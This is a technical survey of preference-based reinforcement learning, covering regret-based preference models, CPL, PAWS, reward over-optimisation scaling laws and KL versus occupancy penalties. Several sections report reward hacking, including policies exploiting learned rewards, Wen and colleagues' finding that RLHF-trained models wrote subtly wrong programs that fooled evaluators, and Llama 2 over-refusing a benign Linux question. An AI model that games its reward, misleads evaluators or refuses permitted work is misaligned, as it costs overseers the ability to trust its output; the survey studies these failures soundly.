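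Zhang and Ying propose a method for systems with random dynamics that doesn't learn a reward model. The program changes the policy slightly, runs the old and new versions, and has several people judge each pair of runs. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate from their votes how much better one version is, then moves the policy in the direction of the improvement. In their simulations with random dynamics, the method did better than DPO and PPO. It needs new judgements throughout training, whereas DPO can learn from an existing set of comparisons. Contrastive preference learning also trains a policy directly on comparisons and can be used beyond text. It assumes that people judge the quality of the actions rather than the sum of the rewards.

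## What a comparison measures (2022–2026)

To learn from a comparison, a program must assume what the person judged. Most methods since 2017 assume that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people prefer the clip with lower *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

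### Walking towards a goal and away from it

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip, it starts five steps from the goal and walks to three steps away. In another, it starts three steps away and walks back to five. Most people would probably prefer the first clip, but the standard model predicts that they will split evenly, because the rewards in each clip sum to −2. Setting the reward to minus the distance from the goal would not change the prediction, since 5 + 4 + 3 and 3 + 4 + 5 are both 12.

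If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. The approach clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, because every step was the best one. The retreat clip has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4, for two steps in the wrong direction and two more to undo them. Regret then takes the place of summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

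$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

People should therefore choose the approach clip 98 per cent of the time.

The models also differ in how they treat dangers just beyond the end of a clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a wall when its clip ends, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so the summed-reward model rates the car that is about to crash higher.

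Where chance matters, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. $A^*$ is the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the gamble that DPO got wrong, the risky action returns 4 on average and the safe one always returns 3. The risky action has a regret of 0 and the safe one a regret of 1, so people who judge by regret choose the risky action 73 per cent of the time, even when it has just returned 0. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is presented.

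### What perfect answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret would identify the best policies even if people never made a mistake, while answers based on summed reward would not always do so. Suppose a risky action has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, and a safe action earns nothing. Someone who always prefers the higher reward will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11. Those rankings therefore can't show whether the risk is worth taking, which it is only if the prize is worth more than 10. Someone who judges by regret would prefer the safe action at 9 and the risky one at 11.

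Comparing clips by regret can also detect a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparing equally long clips by summed reward cannot. If the walking robot earned +1 per step instead of −1, it would do best by never arriving, and the retreat clip would no longer have the higher regret.

### A delivery game with human judges

To find out how real people judge, Knox and colleagues hired participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In their game, a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move subtracts one point on plain road and two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock subtracts one. The participants learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test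 of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate both quantities for every clip and see which one predicted the answers better. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50 per cent. Regret was therefore the better predictor, but neither model was very accurate. Their losses are roughly like giving each recorded choice a probability of 57 per cent under the regret model and 54 per cent under the summed-reward model. Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

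The choice of model also affected what the van learned. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than random driving.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but it comes from one small game whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants. The regret model is also harder to use. Testing a candidate reward requires finding the best behaviour under it, which would normally mean solving the task again after every update. Knox and colleagues instead estimated that behaviour from a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six features.

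### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but a program fits the usual reward model to their answers. The two models have the same mathematical form, a sum of one number per step, so the program still finds numbers that fit. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that these numbers estimate the optimal advantage, not the reward.

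The mistake is harmless if the estimate is perfect. In every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy gets the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time. Learning may even become easier. The walking robot's true reward is −1 for a step in either direction, so the robot has to reach the goal to find out which way is better. Its optimal advantage is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, so it can find out immediately. In tests on 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with the estimated advantage than with the true reward.

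Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual method works so well even though it describes people poorly. It could also fit the 2017 result in Enduro, where raters rewarded progress towards passing a car. But it can't explain why Christiano's policies sometimes did better with synthetic labels than with the true reward, because the program that produced those labels compared summed rewards.

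An imperfect estimate can do harm. Comparing equally long clips doesn't determine the constant added to every step's score, so the program might score a step forward at 1.5 and a step back at −0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns one point per round trip, so a robot that maximises its total score will never finish. If every round trip loses points, the robot will instead end the run when it can, which is bad in tasks where it should keep going.

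Knox and colleagues compared maximising the total score with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the score of the best available round trip predicted which approach would do better. They reduced the problem by letting clips extend past the end of a run into idle steps worth nothing, which moved the best score in each state towards 0 but not all the way.

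Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem of the constant, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their ranking. TAMER had chosen the action with the highest predicted approval 15 years earlier, for much the same reason.

### Comparing complete responses

The same argument gives a different account of how language models learn from comparisons. Knox and colleagues treat a complete response as one action in a conversation, followed by the user's reply. Developers train a model to maximise the score of each response separately, as though the discount factor were 0. The program is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage, but if it is a reward, this training ignores the rest of the conversation. An advantage already includes the later turns, so maximising it one response at a time is correct.

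Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord without giving the reason, and a rater must choose between a generic letter and a response that asks what the letter is about. A rater who considers only the present turn may prefer the letter, while one who thinks ahead may prefer the question. Only the second rater's choices would train the model to ask. Knox and colleagues' evidence that people think ahead comes from the delivery game, not from people rating text.

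For a single prompt with no later turns, the regret model gives exactly the same probabilities as the summed-reward model, because the values of the first and last states drop out of the comparison, as in DPO's derivation. This covers the summaries that Stiennon's labellers compared. The distinction matters when people judge part of a response. Neither a right nor a wrong step in an unfinished proof has earned any reward yet, but the wrong one makes a correct result less likely.

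### Learning a policy from clips without a reward model

If comparisons reveal advantages, a program can use them to train a policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this by adding a bonus for spread-out actions to the objective, with weight $\alpha$. As in DPO, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to an exponential, here $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. These exponentials add up to $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$, where both $Q^*$ and $V^*$ now include the bonus, so

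$$\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

The optimal advantage of an action is therefore $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability. Contrastive preference learning, or CPL, puts this into the regret model. If people preferred clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S^+-S^-)}},\qquad S=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums over the two clips. Suppose the walking robot steps forward with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the approach clip has a score of 2 ln 0.8 = −0.45 and the retreat clip 2 ln 0.2 = −3.22. The predicted preference for the approach is 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a robot that steps either way equally often, so training on this comparison makes steps forward more likely.

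The clips can start in different states and stop in the middle of a run, because each advantage compares an action only with the alternatives in the same state. The dynamics can also be random, since the advantage averages over what might happen next. In the earlier gamble, CPL would reach the right answer if people judged by regret, but it would make the same mistake as DPO if they judged by the payment they saw.

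Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action and both clips start in the same state. Adding a term for the reference policy to the reward turns the log-probabilities into log-ratios. Because both clips start in the same state, it doesn't matter whether people judge reward or advantage, so DPO needs no assumption about regret.

CPL also determines the unknown constant, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. But many policies can fit a limited set of comparisons, including ones that prefer actions absent from the data. For example, log-scores of −1 for the preferred clip and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −5 and −7, although the recorded actions are much less likely in the second case. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a number below 1. With 0.5, the gap is 0.5 in the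 first case and −1.5 in the second, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the recorded behaviour.

### Results on robot arms and walkers

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recorded runs from policies that succeeded about half the time. Given exact positions, and with each clip in only one comparison, CPL beat the other methods on five tasks. Given images, CPL did about as well on most tasks as a method that first learned a reward, but it trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, the labels came from a program that judged clips by regret, exactly as CPL assumes people do.

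CPL had mixed results in tests with human labels on simulated walkers. On one dataset for the one-legged Hopper, it scored 109, compared with 89 for the better of two methods with a learned reward. On a dataset for a two-legged walker, it scored 48, compared with 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels did not follow the regret model, because one person produced them all using rules planned in advance.

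More recent evidence comes from Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*. They also learn an advantage, but they use only its total over each clip, because a comparison cannot show which step mattered. PAWS trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, giving every action in clip $\sigma$ the weight

$$w(\sigma)=e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the clip's total advantage. With $\lambda=1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy imitate only a few clips, and a large one makes it imitate good and bad clips alike. The program sets $\lambda$ through the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Four clips with weights of 7.4, 1, 1 and 1 count as about 1.9 clips. For the robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues set this number to a tenth of the data.

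The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two columns are averages over ten simulated robot-arm tasks with a program as judge. The last two come from ten people, each of whom made 50 comparisons per task.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons | Pressing a button, human labels | Opening a door, human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 46.2 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 73.6 |
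| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Preference Transformer (learned reward) | 50.1 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 | 86.0 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 | 57.2 | 82.2 |

With 50 comparisons from the program, CPL did worse than plain imitation. PAWS had a clear lead with 500, but with human labels its lead was clear only on the door task. When Taranovic and colleagues weighted single steps instead of whole clips, the results with 500 comparisons fell to 67 per cent with the simple network and 63 per cent with the transformer, so most of the improvement came from keeping the clips whole.

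Their data suited this approach because each clip came from a policy that was fairly good or fairly bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a clip mixes good and bad actions. The results also don't show that people judge by regret. The program's labels again came from an expert policy's advantages, and the human test compared learning methods rather than theories of how people judge.

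### When people do not know the best behaviour

To judge regret, a person needs some idea of what the best behaviour would have been. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that the person may not know this. They suggest that people instead add the reward in the clip to a rough estimate of what the policy they are watching will earn afterwards, which requires only a guess about what the robot will do next.

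Their model also predicts a preference for the approach clip. If we ignore discounting and assume that the robot walks straight to the goal after each clip, the approach has a total of −5 and the retreat −7, so people should choose the approach 88 per cent of the time. In a third clip, the robot walks from twenty steps away to eighteen, for a total of −20. Their model predicts that people will almost always prefer the retreat clip to this one, because the retreat starts much closer to the goal. The regret model predicts that people will choose the third clip 98 per cent of the time, because the robot walks in the right direction. Such comparisons could help decide between the models, but Assmus and colleagues used programs rather than people as judges.

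Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their assumption is less realistic when the judge has little expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was usually hard to find, and regret still predicted people's answers better than summed reward. They also compared their assumption with the one behind learning from demonstrations, that people can perform a task nearly optimally, which is often harder than recognising good behaviour. In 2023, they conceded that regret does not describe everyone's preferences, and proposed using training and question design to influence how people judge.

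These replies defend regret as an approximate description of people, but they don't prevent a judge's mistakes from affecting the policy. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut may mark down a van that turns away from its destination to take the shortcut. CPL would then make that turn less likely. If people instead compared complete deliveries from the same starting point, they would need to know only what each delivery cost, and the summed-reward and regret models would predict the same preferences. But the judge would have to watch both vans to the end, and the answer would not show which turn had made the difference.

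## Exploiting errors in the learned reward (2020–2025)

Even if every judge were right, a reward model would contain errors, because it estimates scores from a limited number of comparisons. Training a policy on it increases the effect of these errors. Suppose a reward model overrates half of all answers by one point and underrates the other half by the same amount, so it is right on average. A policy trained to raise its score will write more of the overrated answers and fewer of the underrated ones. Its answers will then be scored too high on average, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

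As training continues, the learned reward may keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Atari games in 2018, but text has no game score, so researchers needed another way to measure over-optimisation.

### Asking people at every stage

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different strength of KL penalty, and asked human labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that moved a little way from the starting model wrote better summaries. Beyond that, labellers liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 for the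 larger of their final policies.

The word-matching measure ROUGE had the same problem. When a program wrote many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when it used a learned reward to choose.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Measuring a whole curve with people is expensive, because every point on it takes many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the people with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these pairs. They then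 optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most experiments. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but the selected answers still differ from its usual ones, with a KL divergence of

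$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score then followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The table uses invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$ for best-of-n.

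| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 43 answers gives the best result here, and choosing from 60,000 loses most of the gain. In general, the best-of-n formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak, while the reinforcement learning formula returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

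Results for a single question are much less regular. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the top one by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

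### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors alone would not make quality fall. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a true score and independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. An answer with a proxy score 5 points above average then has a true score that is, on average, 5 × 4/5 = 4 points above average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

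Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra text stops helping. They expect this kind of error to explain most of the decline.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

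In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, so stopping training early would have worked as well. They warn that other training settings might change this result.

Their formula also suggests how much continued labelling could help. If researchers divide the same distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\ln k$. At the distance where a single round peaks, its gain is $\beta d$, so four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. They did not test whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, as this prediction assumes.

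### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With weak penalties, quality peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined.

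Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

They also tested two variants of DPO that use a different loss. Let $x$ be $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. The losses are

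$$\text{DPO: }\ln(1+e^{-x}),\qquad \text{SLiC: }\max(0,1-x),\qquad \text{IPO: }(x-1)^2$$

At $x=3$, DPO still pushes the two answers slightly further apart, SLiC does nothing, and IPO pulls them back towards a gap of 1. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and over-optimised less, while SLiC did about as badly as DPO.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately. In Gao's experiments, the size of the policy had hardly mattered, but the size of the reward model had. The two results are compatible because in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model. Smaller models also relied more on length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

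### Answers that only look correct

In all these experiments, researchers treated the judge's verdict as correct, whether the judge was a person, a gold model or GPT-4. If a policy learned to fool the judge, its measured quality would go up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this kind of error, and mention the simulated gripper that only appeared to grasp an object.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this in text. They compared people's verdicts with known correct answers, before and after the models were trained, to see whether people became worse at judging whether answers were correct. Some earlier research had deliberately used rewards that were easy to exploit, but these models learned to convince people of wrong answers under standard training.

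In a programming task, for instance, the trained models wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed all the evaluators' tests. Suppose a program that should find the largest number in a list starts from zero and updates that value only when a number in the list is larger. Given −3, −7 and −2, it returns 0 instead of −2, but an evaluator who tries only positive numbers will approve it. The models' programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

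Better reward models would not solve this, since even a perfect model of the evaluators would approve the same programs. Researchers also cannot easily test a remedy on a model deliberately trained to deceive, because Wen and colleagues found that a method's success at detecting deliberate deception does not reliably predict whether it will detect deception that arises by accident.

### Objective mismatch

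Engineers had met a related problem in *model-based* control, where a program learns a model of a machine's dynamics and then uses it to choose actions. The program trains the model to predict the next state accurately, but a more accurate model doesn't always help the machine do its task better. Suppose one model of a walking robot is very accurate while a foot is in the air but wrong when the foot hits the ground, and another is slightly inaccurate everywhere. The first may have the smaller average error, yet the robot may fall more often when using that model.

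This is known as *objective mismatch*. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applies the idea to RLHF, whose three stages have separate goals. Researchers train the reward model to agree with recorded choices, train the policy to raise the learned reward, and evaluate the result with benchmarks or new human judgements. They often assume that success at one stage carries over to the next. The paper argues that nobody has shown this, and reports that reward models typically agree with only 60 to 75 per cent of choices outside their training data.

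One of their examples is the chat model Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggest that reward models score cautious but unhelpful phrases too highly, and that the policy learns to produce them. They also think the mismatch matters more for text than for control, since an open-ended conversation has a less specific goal than a control task.

Lambert and Calandra's position paper doesn't measure the mismatch, but the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues provide some measurements. For DPO and SLiC, the trained model's accuracy in predicting people's choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better at both. Lambert and Calandra had expected DPO to solve only part of the problem. It combines the reward model and the policy, but their joint training can still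 diverge from what evaluators measure.

### Testing the KL penalty on control problems

The KL penalty came from control. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested whether the form now standard for text also works in control. They start with a *base policy*, such as an imitation of human drivers, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

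They used five environments:

| Environment | Base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars joining a motorway | Imitation of a standard model of human driving | Short average journey time | High average speed |
| Lockdown rules in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak | Imitation of governments' and hand-written strategies | Includes the political cost of decisions | Leaves out some political costs |
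| Insulin for a simulated diabetes patient | Imitation of an established insulin controller | Low health risk | Mainly low spending on insulin |
| RLHF | A 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained by imitation | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Score from a 70-million-parameter reward model |
| A robot watering tomatoes on a small grid | A good policy with 10 per cent random actions | Number of watered tomatoes | Also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered |

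For example, a car learned to stop on a motorway slip road and block everyone behind it. Traffic on the motorway then flowed faster, which raised the average speed, but the drivers behind the car never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of keeping the new policy near the base policy. An *action limit* penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the steps of a run, as the KL penalty does. An *occupancy limit* penalises differences between their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there. They tested each limit with KL divergence and with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is more sensitive to rare behaviour.

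A program can calculate action probabilities exactly but has to estimate occupancy measures. To do so, it collects runs from both policies and trains a second network to tell which policy a given state and action came from. If the network is accurate, its output is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the new policy visits that state and action to how often the other policy does. The program turns this into a penalty and subtracts it from the proxy reward.

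The table gives the median true reward across five training runs. The figures for cars and insulin are in thousands, and higher is better for every figure.

| Training | Cars | Lockdowns | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action limit, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
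| Action limit, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy limit, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as action limit | 6.86 |
| Occupancy limit, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Not tested separately | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

Without a limit, training on the proxy made the policy worse than the base policy in every environment. The action limit prevented this, but it barely improved on the base policy for lockdowns and did not improve on it for insulin. The occupancy limit did better on all four control problems. For insulin, it achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

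These results use the best strength of each limit, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. An engineer with only the proxy could not do that. Comparing states alone, instead of states with actions, gave better results for lockdowns but was unreliable for the cars. For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the true reward because a policy could also exploit the large reward model that supplied it, so a gold model is a useful substitute for the truth only up to a point.

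### Half a unit less insulin

The insulin problem shows why keeping a policy's actions close to those of a base policy can fail. Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy whose doses were close to the base policy's but slightly lower on average, because insulin costs money. The patient's typical glucose level was nevertheless far outside the healthy range.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the target glucose level is 120. Food adds 10 points at every step, and each unit of insulin removes one. The base policy gives about 10 units, with a random variation of about one unit, and adds 0.01 units for every point above 120. A new policy gives half a unit less in every state. The two policies' doses overlap so much that their KL divergence is only 0.125 per step. But glucose now rises a little at every step until it reaches 170, where the correction makes up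 for the missing half unit.

Under the base policy, glucose varies around 120 with a standard deviation of about 7, so it almost never reaches 170. The KL divergence between the two long-run distributions of glucose is about 25, or 200 times the divergence between the doses. Penalizing the divergence in glucose would therefore discourage this policy, while penalizing the divergence in doses might not.

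Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no formula of this general type for limiting actions is safe for every system. In their proof, the new policy doubles a small chance of moving from a good state to a bad one whose proxy reward is too high. The difference at each step can be arbitrarily small if the run is long enough for the effect to build up.

### The case for χ² divergence

For an occupancy limit they can give a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each policy's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

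$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here χ² compares the two occupancy measures. If $r=0.8$ and χ² is 1, the square-root term subtracts 0.6, so a proxy improvement of 0.9 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If χ² is 4, the term subtracts 1.2, and the same proxy improvement no longer guarantees any true improvement. The formula also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy might do. In some problems the right-hand side can't rise above zero, even though a better policy exists.

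χ² divergence gives far more weight than KL divergence to behaviour that has become much more common. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an answer divided by its old one. The KL divergence is the mean of $\ln\rho$ over the new policy's answers, and χ² is the mean of $\rho-1$ over the same answers. An answer that is now 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and 999 in the second.

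Suppose a language model writes a piece of nonsense once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy makes the nonsense $e^{20}$ times as likely relative to other answers, and writes it 99.8 per cent of the time. With a χ² penalty of the same strength, the ratio $\rho$ rises only in proportion to the score, and the nonsense appears 11 times in a million. But an equally rare excellent answer would also stay rare.

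In the RLHF experiment, the advantage of χ² was small but consistent. In the median of five runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's answers to the base policy's 52.8 per cent of the time with χ² and 51.5 per cent with KL. All five runs with χ² were between 52 and 54 per cent, but one run with KL fell to 12 per cent because the policy had exploited the reward model.

### From single answers to longer tasks

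Text is an exception to the insulin problem. If the whole answer counts as one action, the prompt is the only state in which the policy acts, and both policies receive the same prompts. The probability of each prompt therefore cancels when the program compares the policies, leaving only the difference between their answers. An action limit is then the same as an occupancy limit.

For KL divergence, this also holds token by token. A policy can produce the text "They smiled" only by writing "They" and then "smiled", so the text's probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token probability stays close to the reference policy's, the policy can't reach unfamiliar text without incurring a KL penalty at each step. A glucose level of 170 can result from many sequences of doses and meals, so the dose probabilities alone don't determine how likely it is.

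The usual KL penalty therefore works partly because text has simple dynamics. A model that uses tools or holds a long conversation receives replies from outside, so it no longer meets the conditions of the proof. Suppose a model that manages files becomes slightly less likely to make a backup before each change. Each action still looks normal, but after hundreds of changes there may be no recent backup. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two limits to diverge in such tasks, but the language model they tested wrote only single answers. Using an occupancy limit for a longer task would also require estimating how often the model reaches each state of a conversation or file system, and these states are much harder to describe than a glucose level.

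## How errors accumulate in machines and in text (2010–2025)

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, so the result depends heavily on how good that starting point is. Since 2019, preference training of text has started from a pretrained language model. Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to do what people did in recorded examples. Christiano's robots started with random movements. An engineer could also train a robot by imitation first, but theory suggests that this is harder when actions are continuous, like forces and steering angles, than when they are tokens from a fixed list, because of how small mistakes can accumulate.

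### A small error at every step

Suppose a machine should stay at position 0, but its controller adds a small error $e$ at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+e$$

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by $a$, so deviations shrink by a fifth per step when $a=0.8$ and grow by a fifth when $a=1.2$. If the machine starts with no deviation and each step adds an error $e$, the deviation after $t$ steps is $e\,(a^t-1)/(a-1)$. After fifty steps this is about 5$e$ for $a=0.8$ and 45,000$e$ for $a=1.2$. If $e$ is a tenth of a millimetre, those deviations are about half a millimetre and 4.5 metres.

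Researchers call this build-up *compounding error*. It can be a serious problem even in stable systems, although the formula suggests that it is serious only in unstable ones, where $a$ is above 1.

### A limit that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much compounding can cost. Suppose that, in the states an expert visits, a learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, so here a lower $J$ is better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

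$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of a mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other appears because a mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the learner may do badly for the rest of the run. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the probability of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the resulting loss is at most 100, so the limit is 10.

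Some problems really are this bad, up to a constant factor. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an expected number of mistakes of

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

If a predictor relies on its own output and every symbol should repeat the one before, one slip makes all later symbols wrong until a second slip cancels it. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 symbols when it sees the correct previous symbol makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 symbols when it relies on its own output, and about 284 in 1,000.

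In many tasks a mistake is easier to repair. If an expert who took over right after a mistake would lose at most $u$ because of it, the learner's extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. With $u=3$, the limit in the first example falls from 10 to 0.3.

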